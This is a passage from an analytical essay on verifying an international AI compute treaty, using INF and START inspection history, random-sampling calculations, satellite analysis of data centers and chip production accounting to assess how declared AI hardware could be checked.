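By August 29, American teams had made 114 inspections covering 129 of the 130 Soviet sites. At the remaining site, the Votkinsk missile factory, American monitors took up permanent posts at the gates instead. Soviet teams made 31 inspections. The Federation of American Scientists gives totals of 117 American and 34 Soviet inspections.

The inspectors recorded 7,681 items, 90 (1.2%) fewer than the 7,771 the two governments had declared. Harahan's account of the baseline period does not explain the difference. Votkinsk may explain part of it, since the Soviet Union had listed 36 unfinished SS-20s there in November and no baseline team counted the missiles there. Some missiles may have been in transit, and Soviet crews began destroying others on July 22, before the inspections were over. One of the published totals could also be wrong.

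Nothing suggests that the 90 items were hidden. Still, a compute treaty should require inspectors to account for every such difference by cause, such as items being in transit, destroyed or at places the inspectors did not visit. Otherwise, a suspicious government could read a harmless gap as evidence of cheating.

The inspectors also needed reliable dimensions, because their right to open a container depended on its size. Each state declared the dimensions of its own missiles. If a state had overstated the size of its smallest missile stage, inspectors might not have been allowed to search a shed that could hold one. In May 1988 the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, settled the matter by agreeing that each side would measure samples of the other's equipment.

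Commander John Williams led an American team to six Soviet sites where missiles were awaiting destruction. For each type, the team randomly chose one missile, one launcher and one piece of associated equipment. It measured their length, width, height and weight independently of the declared data, and every American team then used these figures. A Soviet team did the same with American missiles. Because of these few careful measurements, more than a hundred hurried teams did not have to trust the host's figures.

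### START I's baseline in 1995

START I's baseline period began on March 1, 1995. A week earlier, in a *DoD News Briefing* (1995), Brigadier General Gregory Govan, the director of the American inspection agency, compared the plan to balancing a checkbook, with a complete audit first and spot checks during the year. Americans would visit 65 locations in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the other side would visit 36 American sites. Govan first gave the American total as 38, but corrected it after a reporter noticed that two of the sites were only inspectors' points of entry.

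*A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997) reports that by June 28, American teams had made 73 inspections in the former Soviet Union, and teams from there had made 36 in the United States. The teams finished on time except for one visit, which the United States and Russia postponed because the site was close to the fighting in Chechnya. The 73 inspections exceed the 65 planned locations, perhaps because some locations contained more than one declared facility.

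START I's timetable was similar to the INF Treaty's, but much of START I's text concerned what a host might do after learning which site would be inspected. Under the State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the host then had one hour to stop any missile, launcher, or container large enough to hold either from leaving the site. When inspectors arrived, they received a marked diagram and a reason for each absent item, and they could guard the exits.

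Once a baseline inspection started, the owner had 18 hours to return mobile missiles that were away from their base, unless something beyond its control prevented it. Inspectors could then read the unique identifiers. They accepted any measurement within 3% of the declared figure.

The protocol also covered disagreements during inspections. If an object looked wrong, inspectors asked the escort for an explanation. If that did not settle the question, the escort took two instant photographs, one for each side, and the explanations went into the report. Inspectors were not allowed to use a camera themselves. Govan said his agency's role was to record unambiguously what it saw, while the government decided whether to complain.

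### Spot checks after the baseline

A baseline inspection becomes less useful as the site changes, so all three treaties allowed a set number of short-notice visits each year. The INF Treaty gave each side 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side had made 105 visits by June 1994. That was the full number allowed by then (3 × 20 + 3 × 15).

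START I allowed 15 visits a year to check updated data, with no more than two at any one facility, and another ten to check the number of warheads on a missile. Inspectors could avoid wasting these limited visits. If fewer than 70% of a base's bombers would be present, for example, the team leader could choose another site or go home without using up a visit.

New START had no baseline inspections. The parties already had START I's final data, which they had updated in July 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Instead, each side could make 18 short-notice visits a year:

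- **Type One**, up to ten a year, took place at missile, submarine and bomber bases. Inspectors checked the numbers and types of weapons there and counted the warheads on one missile of their choice.
- **Type Two**, up to eight a year, took place at storage sites, repair shops, test ranges and other facilities for weapons that were not deployed. Inspectors could also use these visits to confirm that the other side had destroyed a missile or had really stopped using a former site.

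On both types of visit, inspectors could compare the identifiers at the site with the latest version of the list. American officials argued that New START's 18 yearly visits were roughly equivalent to START I's 28, because a Type One inspection served two purposes. Russia also had fewer facilities open to inspection, perhaps 34 under New START compared with about 60 under START I, so the yearly quota per 100 facilities rose slightly, from 47 visits to 53.

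### How many random checks are enough

A Type One inspection examined the warheads on only one missile. Suppose that 5% of a country's missiles secretly carried more warheads than declared. An inspector who chose one missile at random would have had only a 5% chance of finding a false entry. Repetition improves the odds, and the improvement is easy to calculate. Let f be the share of entries that are false and n the number of random checks:

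- One check misses the false entries with probability 1 − f.
- If the checks are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − f)^n.
- The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n.

For the missiles, ten visits in a year give a detection chance of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Thirty visits over three years raise it to 79%. A state might risk this kind of cheating for a few months, but continuing for years would be much more dangerous.

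To find how many checks give a 95% chance of detection, set (1 − f)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

For a 1% shortfall, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so inspectors need 299 checks. Dividing three by the shortfall gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Share of Site A's chips missing | Chips missing | H100-equivalents missing | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
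|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,080 | 25,200 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 5,040 | 12,600 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 1,008 | 2,520 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 252 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the site, so the same 299 checks would do for a million chips. This makes sampling very attractive for large data centers, but a small percentage of a large site is still a lot of computing. Even a 0.1% shortfall at Site A is nearly 16 times the MIRI draft's threshold for a cluster. Seven missing chips would be enough to exceed that threshold. For a 95% chance of noticing the loss, inspectors would have to check about 35,000 chips, more than a third of the site.

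The formula also depends on several assumptions, each of which a host could try to undermine:

- **The choice is random, and the host cannot predict it.** If the operator suggests which racks to open, the result is worthless.
- **The checks are spread out.** Suppose the missing 1% came from 14 completely empty racks. A team that opened five racks and checked all 360 chips in them would have only a 5% chance of choosing one of the empty ones.
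- **Every check works.** If half the false entries pass inspection because of convincing fake labels, the team needs 598 checks instead of 299.
- **Nothing moves during the inspection.** Otherwise the operator could carry servers from racks that the team has finished with to racks that it has not reached.
- **The false entries are on the list.** A sample of listed serial numbers can reveal that a chip is missing, but not that the site has extra chips or that another site exists.

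A single mismatch is also weak evidence of cheating. If Site A reports its replacements in monthly batches, up to 420 chips may differ from the register just before a report is due. With 299 checks, an honest operator would then have a 71% chance of at least one mismatch. START I's rule that the host must explain absences when inspectors arrive would help, because the operator could update the register at the briefing, before it knows which chips the inspectors will choose.

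### A baseline inspection of Site A

Suppose that Norway has declared Site A and that China sends a team of ten to check the entry. START I's timetable needs only a few changes:

| Step | START I baseline | Site A |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of arrival | At least 16 hours | The same |
| Naming the site | 4 to 48 hours after landing | The same, in Oslo |
| Freeze | Within 1 hour; no missiles, launchers or large containers may leave | Within 1 hour; no computer equipment may enter or leave |
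| Travel | Within 9 hours | Within 4 hours, since the site is about 130 kilometers away |
| Briefing | Up to 1 hour, with totals, a marked diagram and reasons for absences | The same, with a current file of serial numbers and rack positions |
| Inspection | 24 hours, or longer if necessary | 24 hours for 299 checks; more than 5 days for 2,995 |
| Report | Within 4 hours | The same |

START I barred missiles from leaving a base before an inspection because the main fear was that the base had too many. An operator that had sent chips to a secret cluster would have too few at its declared site, and would want to bring them back before the inspectors arrived. A 1% shortfall at Site A is 252 servers, which a few trucks could carry. A freeze for AI hardware should therefore cover deliveries as well as removals, with staff logs and camera recordings to show that the operator obeyed it until the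 inspectors arrived.

After the briefing, the team would put a numbered seal on each of the 1,400 racks so that nobody could move servers unseen. Two inspectors would watch the exits while the other eight worked in pairs. A pair might count one rack every ten seconds, so the four pairs could finish in about an hour.

The team would then use dice to choose 299 rack positions from the diagram, which would reassure the operator that the inspectors were not targeting a particular customer. Sampling positions instead of serial numbers allows the team to include positions that the operator says are empty. A technician would open the server at each chosen position, and a pair of inspectors would compare its chips with the file. If each server takes ten minutes, the four pairs would need about 12.5 hours to check 299 servers. Checking all 25,200 would take them 44 days of continuous work.

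The inspectors should count each four-chip server as one check, because an operator would probably remove whole servers, in which case checking more than one chip per server adds no information. They should also walk through every room on the diagram that can power and cool at least 12 kilowatts of computers, in case it contains equipment missing from the file.

Electronic checks could supplement this. Collecting signed reports from all 100,800 chips would probably take minutes, while inspectors would use the opened servers to test whether the chips are where the file lists them. They could also watch the chips in an opened server send their reports again.

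START I barred inspectors from hampering or delaying the work of a base, and a similar rule would be difficult to follow at a computing site. Opening 299 servers would switch off at most 1.2% of Site A, but even one missing server can interrupt a training run that uses the whole cluster. The operator might prefer a single planned pause, which would be acceptable if the team sealed the servers as soon as it had rolled dice to choose them.

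Commander Williams's sample measurements could also be adapted to chips. Before the baseline period, specialists from both sides could take a few chips of each model, record their markings and internal structure, and measure their speed. Inspectors would then only have to recognize the model and look up its agreed value.

However, copying START I's 3% tolerance would be a mistake. A 3% discrepancy in an SS-20's length is half a meter, but the same discrepancy in Site A's capacity is 7,560 H100-equivalents, more than 470 times the threshold for a cluster.

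Baseline inspections of the largest data centers look manageable. Fifty sites like Site A would need fewer visits than American teams made in two months in 1988. Visiting every small cluster would be much harder, but inspectors could visit a random sample, using the same formula as for chips. If 1% of 10,000 small clusters had false entries, 299 random visits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would show that the country's list was unreliable, but nearly all the false entries would remain undiscovered.

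### Why a count says little about use

The treaties regulated the mere presence of missiles. An SS-20 found in a shed after the 1991 deadline would have violated the INF Treaty, whatever its owner intended to do with it. Under START I and New START, a missile in a silo counted toward the limits even if nobody ever launched it.

A chip in Site A may be legal until it runs a prohibited program. Site A could finish a prohibited run of 10^24 operations in under three hours, and could repeat it more than 700 times between two quarterly registers without moving any chips. An inspector who arrived the morning after a run would still find the declared 100,800 chips.

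The count is still necessary because it limits how much computing a state could hide. Site A's chips have about 218 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the operator can explain how the chips spent 99% of that time, about 2.2 million chip-hours remain. Assuming again that the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed, this is enough for:

2.18 million × 3,600 seconds × 2,472.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 operations

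If 1% of the chips' time were unexplained, there would therefore be room for seven prohibited training runs. To rule out even one, the operator would have to account for all but about 0.13% of the time. This method, called compute accounting, requires both a correct chip count and evidence of what the counted chips were doing.

### Proposed checks on use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The layers are largely independent, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

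The first relies on security features inside the chips. A chip could sign a record of the code and data it used to train a model, and inspectors could later check that record. This would give the clearest view of how the chips are used, but the evidence would come from the same chip that ran the program. Leading chips probably aren't secure enough for this, and many flaws can't be fixed without replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for instance, would cost $120 billion.

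Two of the layers use separate devices, which could avoid some of this problem. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, so that inspectors could compare it with what the declared program should have sent. The strongest version requires new designs for the hardware next to the chips. Other sensors would measure power use and similar physical signals. A chip that draws far more power than its declared work requires is probably doing something else. Site A would need 1,400 sensors at one per rack, or 100,800 for the more precise version, at one per chip.

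Power readings alone would not prove that a declared training run was real, so the operator would also save copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training from one copy to the next and check that the results approximately matched. Because the model and its data are valuable secrets, they would do this on a small cluster that both sides helped to guard. Like other random sampling, this check is weak if a false entry can pass it. Researchers have found ways a developer might fake a training history, and tests against such fakes are still incomplete.

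The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, all of which depend on people. They need little new technology and could begin soon. How well they would work is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Training a large model in secret probably requires many specialists, which makes a leak more likely, but a government can threaten its own citizens in ways that a company cannot.

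As of 2025, the checks that could start immediately were the least predictable, while the technical ones were probably still open to evasion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras at once, but that most of the methods it reviews for checking how chips are used would need years of research. One of the faster options is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared program. One version might take less than two years to design and test, and technicians could then add it to existing hardware.

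Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips, so that they can run finished models but not join a large training run. In the paper's example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. The method needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. They could also tell something about how the chips are used by looking at cables and network equipment.

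At Site A, each rack of 72 chips could be one such group. A rack on its own would need about 160 days to perform 10^24 operations, so inspectors who checked the links every 90 days would have a good chance of catching a prohibited run before it finished. It could perform 10^22 operations, enough to require approval, in less than two days. The restriction would also prevent Site A from doing any large training that the treaty allowed. Better methods for training over slow connections could gradually make the restriction less effective.

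## Looking for hardware left off the list

The checks at Site A all start from its entry in the register. If Norway had a second data center of the same size and left it out, inspectors could open servers at Site A every week without learning that the other one existed.

Nuclear inspectors distinguish correctness (whether what a state declares is true) from completeness (whether it has declared everything). Random sampling tests only correctness, because it draws from the declared list.

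INF inspectors worked under the same limit. In remarks published by the National Academies, an American inspector said he could visit only the 133 places on the list (Harahan counts 130) and look only for the systems the treaty covered. He stressed that the treaty did not allow "anyplace, anytime" inspections. Richter writes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that inspectors' rights at each site ended at the declared boundary. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* conceded that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had no missile hidden on its territory.

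### Satellites, open roofs and factory gates

The treaties relied mainly on satellites to search the rest of the country. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to use concealment that hampered verification, except for ordinary shelters and covers in deployment areas. Such concealment was itself a violation, so an analyst who saw a new cover over a suspicious shape could complain without first proving what was under it.

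The INF Treaty also made satellite monitoring easier at bases for the SS-25, the longer-range mobile missile that the Soviet Union could keep. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask for a display at one base. Within six hours, Soviet crews had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages and drive the missiles outside, then leave everything in view until 12 hours after the request. A similar display would achieve little at a data center, where an open roof would reveal racks but not the chips in them.

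Another way to limit hidden stocks was to watch the factories. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other, and according to Harahan they watched the gates around the clock and patrolled the perimeter. Soviet inspectors lived near a former Pershing II motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans went to Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20 and still made the SS-25. They worried that a banned SS-20 might leave the plant inside the slightly larger SS-25, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains.

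The inspectors could stop any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and could look inside eight launch canisters a year. They later added an X-ray machine called Cargoscan. For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials refused to let them use it, until the Americans changed their procedures (Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*). Gate monitoring could not reveal missiles that had left before the inspectors arrived. But it kept that plant from adding to a hidden stock, and old missiles gradually become unreliable without spare parts or test flights.

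START I added "suspect-site inspections", a misleading name because they applied only to a short list of plants that both sides had agreed on in advance. Inspectors went there to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles. A state could request a special visit to any other place, but the other side could decline.

### Why the INF talks dropped inspections anywhere

The United States originally asked for much more. In March 1987 its negotiators proposed letting inspectors visit any suspect facility at short notice, with no right of refusal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. In principle, this included sensitive sites.

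The Reagan administration had demanded strict inspections for six years. When the Soviet government seemed ready to agree, the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987) described the problem this caused in Washington, which now had to consider dozens of Soviet inspectors visiting American military facilities. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Soviet side made most of the 1987 proposals for even more intrusive inspections.

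The United States withdrew its demand that August, partly because it feared exposing its own secrets and partly because the bargain had changed in July, when Gorbachev agreed to give up all the missiles. The earlier plan would have let each side keep 100 warheads on such missiles, so a hidden missile could have passed for a permitted one. Under a complete ban, a single sighting anywhere after the deadline would prove a violation, and crews could not openly train with a secret missile or test it.

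Only the first of these reasons would apply to an AI agreement. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories use AI chips too, so governments would have the same fear of exposure. But no serious proposal would abolish AI chips, so millions would remain legal, and a chip outside its declared site would look like any other. An AI agreement therefore needs searches beyond the list more than the INF Treaty did.

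### The missing SS-23s

The best test of whether the INF Treaty's declarations were complete came by accident. The SS-23 was a truck-mounted Soviet missile with a range of about 500 kilometers. The Soviet Union declared 200 of them in the November 1987 data and 239 when the treaty took effect. It destroyed all 239 under American observation and announced in October 1989 that it had finished.

American inspectors had visited Soviet missile bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia during the baseline period. Inspections under the treaty found even small irregularities, such as two SS-12 missiles that should already have left the Saryozek base in Kazakhstan. But the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that the East German, Czechoslovak and Bulgarian armies had 72 more SS-23s, 24 in each country. None was on the Soviet list. If there were 311 SS-23s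 in total, the list left out 23% of them.

In early 1990, after East Germany's communist government fell, news came out there that the army had SS-23s and was destroying them. No satellite or inspector had found the missiles. The United States asked Moscow, which confirmed that it had supplied all three countries. The first figures were confused. According to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990), the State Department understood that Czechoslovakia alone had received 72.

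Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee and a critic of arms control, explained in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) why nobody had been suspicious of the Soviet declaration of 200 SS-23s. The Pentagon had publicly estimated in 1988 that the Soviet Union had "over 75", so American officials readily accepted the much higher declared number. An outside estimate can expose an incomplete list only if it is higher than the number declared.

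The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and the legal dispute was over the word "its". The Soviet government argued that it had transferred the SS-23s before signing, and that the countries that now owned them were not parties to the treaty. An American official said East Germany had dated the transfer of its missiles to 1985. The United States replied that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith, because it should have declared and destroyed every SS-23.

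In September 1991 the US government also found that the Soviet Union had probably violated a narrower rule, which required each superpower to destroy the reentry vehicles it took back when a "program of cooperation" ended. In such a program, an ally owned the missiles while a superpower kept control of their nuclear warheads. The Soviet government maintained that its allies' SS-23s were only for conventional warheads, but the missiles had connecting sections that would have let them carry nuclear ones.

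The American position was awkward because the United States had a program of this kind with West Germany for Pershing IA missiles. It had insisted on keeping those missiles out of the treaty, and West Germany promised separately to scrap them. According to a Senate report that Hafemeister quotes, American negotiators had not asked about similar Soviet programs, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershings. Hafemeister, who worked on the Senate committee's treaty staff, considers the INF violations militarily insignificant. Hyde thought the Soviet conduct was deceitful because Soviet officials had complained loudly about the West German missiles while hiding their own transfers.

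The Soviet reading of "its" seems more natural, which makes the case more worrying for anyone drafting a new treaty, because a declaration could be lawful, pass more than a hundred inspections and still omit nearly a quarter of one type of missile.

The INF Treaty offered no way to make the three countries disarm, and the United States did not delay START I over the matter. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed their missiles. Slovakia destroyed the last parts of its remaining six on October 27, 2000, with American money, according to the Arms Control Association's *Slovakia Completes Destruction of SS-23s* (2000). Bulgaria held out longest and finished destroying its missiles in October 2002, more than 12 years after the discovery. According to *October 30, 2002*, from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, four prime ministers resisted American offers to scrap the SS-23s until the US embassy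 warned that keeping them would block Bulgaria's entry into NATO. *Bulgaria Reaffirms Plan to Destroy SS-23 Missiles* (Ivanova, 2002) reports that only eight were still operational in spring 2002.

A compute declaration could easily have the same gap. Under the MIRI draft, the state where the chips are located declares them. If an American company had moved 50,000 chips to a country outside the agreement a year before signature, neither government would have to list them. To help close the gap, the state where the owner is based should report chips held abroad, even if the host country also reports them. Each state should also list large transfers from the years before signature, including those to countries that have not joined.

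### What a satellite can learn about a data center

Large data centers are much easier to find than mobile missiles because they cannot move and they give off a great deal of heat. The best recent demonstration is Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, from the research group Epoch AI. They studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, mainly using commercial satellite images, and estimated its capacity in four steps:

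1. They identified and measured the cooling units on each building. These show how much heat the building can remove and therefore how much power its computers can use. The total for four AI buildings was 286 megawatts.
2. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or colored blurs that showed a fan was turning. Three of the four buildings were running. Allowing for empty racks, Epoch AI puts their power at 170 megawatts.
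3. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have been available about four months before each building opened. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. They converted these chips into 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Cooling equipment was more informative than the buildings. The campus's northern zone has nearly identical three-story buildings with far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably do not contain powerful AI chips. The images also gave about 20 months' warning, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first building's operation to June 2025.

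The chip count is much less certain. No image showed a chip, and the estimate depends on sales data and on the share of racks in use, which came from a published report. Judging computing capacity by power alone can also be misleading. Site A's racks draw 182 megawatts, only 7% more than Horinger's computers, yet Site A has about three times the capacity because its chips are more efficient.

If the estimate for Site A were as uncertain as the one for Horinger, its range would be about 112,000 to 439,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images could then confirm that Norway had declared a large AI site in the right place, but they might not reveal that the entry was 100,000 too low.

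Differences between the largest sites are easier to see. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has a capacity of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times Horinger's. For American sites, Epoch AI can also check its cooling estimates against building permits and company statements (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). A secret site would have no such documents, and an analyst would have to locate it first.

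### Which clusters are likely to be found

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for checking another country's declaration at different cluster sizes. Their ratings are based on judgment rather than tests. The table adds the power each cluster's racks would draw if they were as efficient as Site A's.

| Size in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
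| Power at Site A's efficiency | 72 MW | 7.2 MW | 720 kW | 72 kW | 12 kW |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No | No |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | No | No | No |
| Supply-chain tracking | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
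| Black-market monitoring | No | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human sources | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Expected time to register all such clusters | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |

The column for 100,000 is convincing because a 72-megawatt load needs a substation and large power lines, and satellites can detect even a buried line while workers dig the trench. Utility records would also identify heavy users, and Scher and colleagues think governments would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. Inspectors could then visit every aluminum smelter and any other site with unusually high consumption to confirm what was inside.

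The column for 10,000 looks optimistic. Many ordinary factories use 7 megawatts, so a search of electricity records would produce a long list of false positives. More efficient chips will also reduce the power a site uses. Each H100-equivalent takes about 2.1 kilowatts at Horinger, compared with 0.72 at Site A. For the same computing capacity, older or less efficient chips will be easier to find with satellite images and power records than the best new ones.

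Public searches give a rough idea of how much outsiders miss. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed more than 500 AI supercomputers using public data, but estimated that they had only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched widely for Chinese AI data centers and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, yet Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. Intelligence agencies have better images and human sources and would surely do better, but finding a country's biggest data centers can still leave most of its chips unaccounted for.

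An independent search can also test a declaration as a whole. Suppose that American analysts find 40 large Chinese data centers before they see China's list. If two are missing from it, the United States has two specific questions to ask. If all 40 are on it, the formula from the inspections of Site A gives a limit:

largest plausible share left out = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

The calculation would give 95% confidence that China had omitted no more than about 7% of its large data centers. However, it assumes that hidden sites are as easy to find as declared ones. A government deliberately hiding a site would choose one that was harder to find, so the calculation is much better at detecting careless omissions than deliberate ones.

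### Challenge inspections

Satellite images and whistleblower tips often raise suspicions that only a visit can settle. The MIRI draft therefore includes challenge inspections, which a state can request at sites that are not on the list. Under the draft's dispute procedure, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The accuser then turns to the treaty's council, a step that can involve a challenge inspection.

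Five days would matter little for a site the size of Site A, since nobody could remove 1,400 racks, the cooling plant and the substation without leaving traces. But five days is long enough to empty a room of a few hundred chips. For small clusters, inspectors would need a timetable closer to the INF one, with a freeze on movements within an hour and arrival within nine hours.

States have been reluctant to use rights of this kind. The Stockholm Document of 1986 allowed 35 states to inspect one another's large military exercises, and the inspected state could not refuse. Harahan counts only five such inspections in 1987, one of them American. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member had requested one by 2025. Accusing another government in public is a serious step, and the accuser is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. States would probably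 make more use of a small yearly quota that let each side visit a few undeclared buildings of its choice without making an accusation.

### Counting from the factory

All these methods search for places. Production accounting looks for a gap in the totals instead, so it can show that chips are missing even when nobody knows where they are. The IAEA uses this approach for uranium and plutonium. For each plant and period, it calculates:

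material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If the records and measurements were perfect, the result would be zero. Applied to all the AI chips in the world, the same idea becomes:

chips made − chips destroyed = chips declared

Suppose factories have made 10.4 million AI chips and owners have destroyed 400,000, so ten million should remain. If states declare only 9.5 million, 5% of the remaining chips are unexplained. Those 500,000 chips are about five times as many as Site A holds. If they were as fast as Site A's, they would amount to 1.25 million H100-equivalents, more than the estimate for Colossus 2. The accounting would have to be accurate to within 1% to ensure that the gap was no larger than one Site A. No realistic accounting could rule out a hidden cluster just above the MIRI draft's threshold, because such a cluster would need only seven chips.

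Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurement uncertainty is 1%, its accounts are uncertain by 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so it supplements the accounts with cameras, seals and frequent visits. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them, whereas some plutonium always sticks to pipes and dissolves in waste. The errors in a chip balance would come from poor records of sales, resales and scrapping, which a determined government could improve.

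The existing stock would be the hardest part, because most of its chips left the factory before anyone was tracking them. Even manufacturers' output is known partly from outside estimates. Cottier and Bye use Epoch AI's figures of 907,000 Ascend 910C and 600,000 Ascend 910B chips sold by the end of March 2026, about 1.51 million in all. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Three more months at the 2025 rate would bring that total to about 1.51 million as well. The match is encouraging but partly luck, since the SemiAnalysis figures start in 2024 and include other Ascend models.

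Smuggling shows that much less is known about where chips go after they are sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. That is 0.4 to 4 times Site A's capacity, and would be 1% to 10% of a stock of 10 million chips.

The balance would still come out right if China found and declared all of these chips, but their owners have good reasons to avoid attention, and officials in Beijing may not have a full list either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without rules that make sellers identify their customers. It expresses only a hope that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's total. A 5% error in the first worldwide balance is therefore not a pessimistic assumption. The error might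 be smaller if manufacturers opened their sales records to inspectors, but 1% looks difficult to reach in the first few years.

New chips should be much easier to account for, because very few companies can make them. At Votkinsk, inspectors lived near the missile factory and stopped vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors could also live near chip factories, but stopping large vehicles would not be enough, because a chip fits in a pocket. They would have to count chips inside the plant, at the stage where each chip is packaged, tested and given a serial number. They would also need to monitor the production lines that make ordinary graphics chips, just as the Americans monitored the permitted SS-25.

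The error would then stop growing. If 500,000 chips were unexplained when monitoring began and the declared stock later doubled, the unexplained share would fall to about 2.5%. Some of the unexplained chips would also fail each year. At the 5% annual replacement rate assumed for Site A, about 387,000 would still work after five years, and they would be increasingly slow compared with new models.

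Memory offers a second way to estimate production. Advanced AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which few companies make. Dividing the memory a chipmaker receives by the amount in each chip gives the largest number of chips it could have built. According to Epoch AI, the supply of this memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of the memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. To hide part of its production, a chipmaker would have to falsify its own records and get its memory suppliers to falsify theirs.

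## Protecting military and commercial secrets

Hidden chips are easier to find when a government reveals more about its factories, sales and data centers. The same information could help an enemy plan an attack or a competitor develop products, so governments and companies have good reasons to reveal as little as possible.

### What a declaration gives away

The most obvious danger is that a state could use a list of declared sites to choose targets. Coordinates as precise as those in the INF data would be good enough to aim a cruise missile at Site A. Such an attack is plausible, since the MIRI draft would permit, as a last resort, "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware" against a state that was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also see an advantage in gathering chips in declared facilities, because other states could disable them more easily.

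Other countries would learn little from Site A's coordinates, because any country with good satellites can find a 182-megawatt data center. They would learn much more from the coordinates of a 500-chip cluster in the basement of a defense ministry.

A rival that knows Site A has a total of 252,000 H100-equivalents on one network can work out how quickly someone could train a model of a given size there. Four registers a year would also show how fast a country's capacity was growing. A low total can be as sensitive as a high one. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". Officials feared that France would stop believing British promises of protection.

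### Why inspections can make an agreement impossible

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the source of the British case, argues that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states sign so few arms agreements, since enough inspectors could always detect the cheating. But inspectors also see other things, so an agreement must be transparent enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side is tempted to exploit what it learns.

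Their model makes this precise. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, a state has no reason to cheat as long as:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a program that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for complying, which a state loses if it is caught or if its new weapons become known. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so monitoring must expose at least a third of programs that have not yet succeeded.

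τ also has a ceiling. Above some level of access, the inspecting side learns so much that it would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. If the ceiling is 50%, the two sides can agree on any level between a third and a half. If it is 25%, no level of inspection works, even though both sides would gain from a deal.

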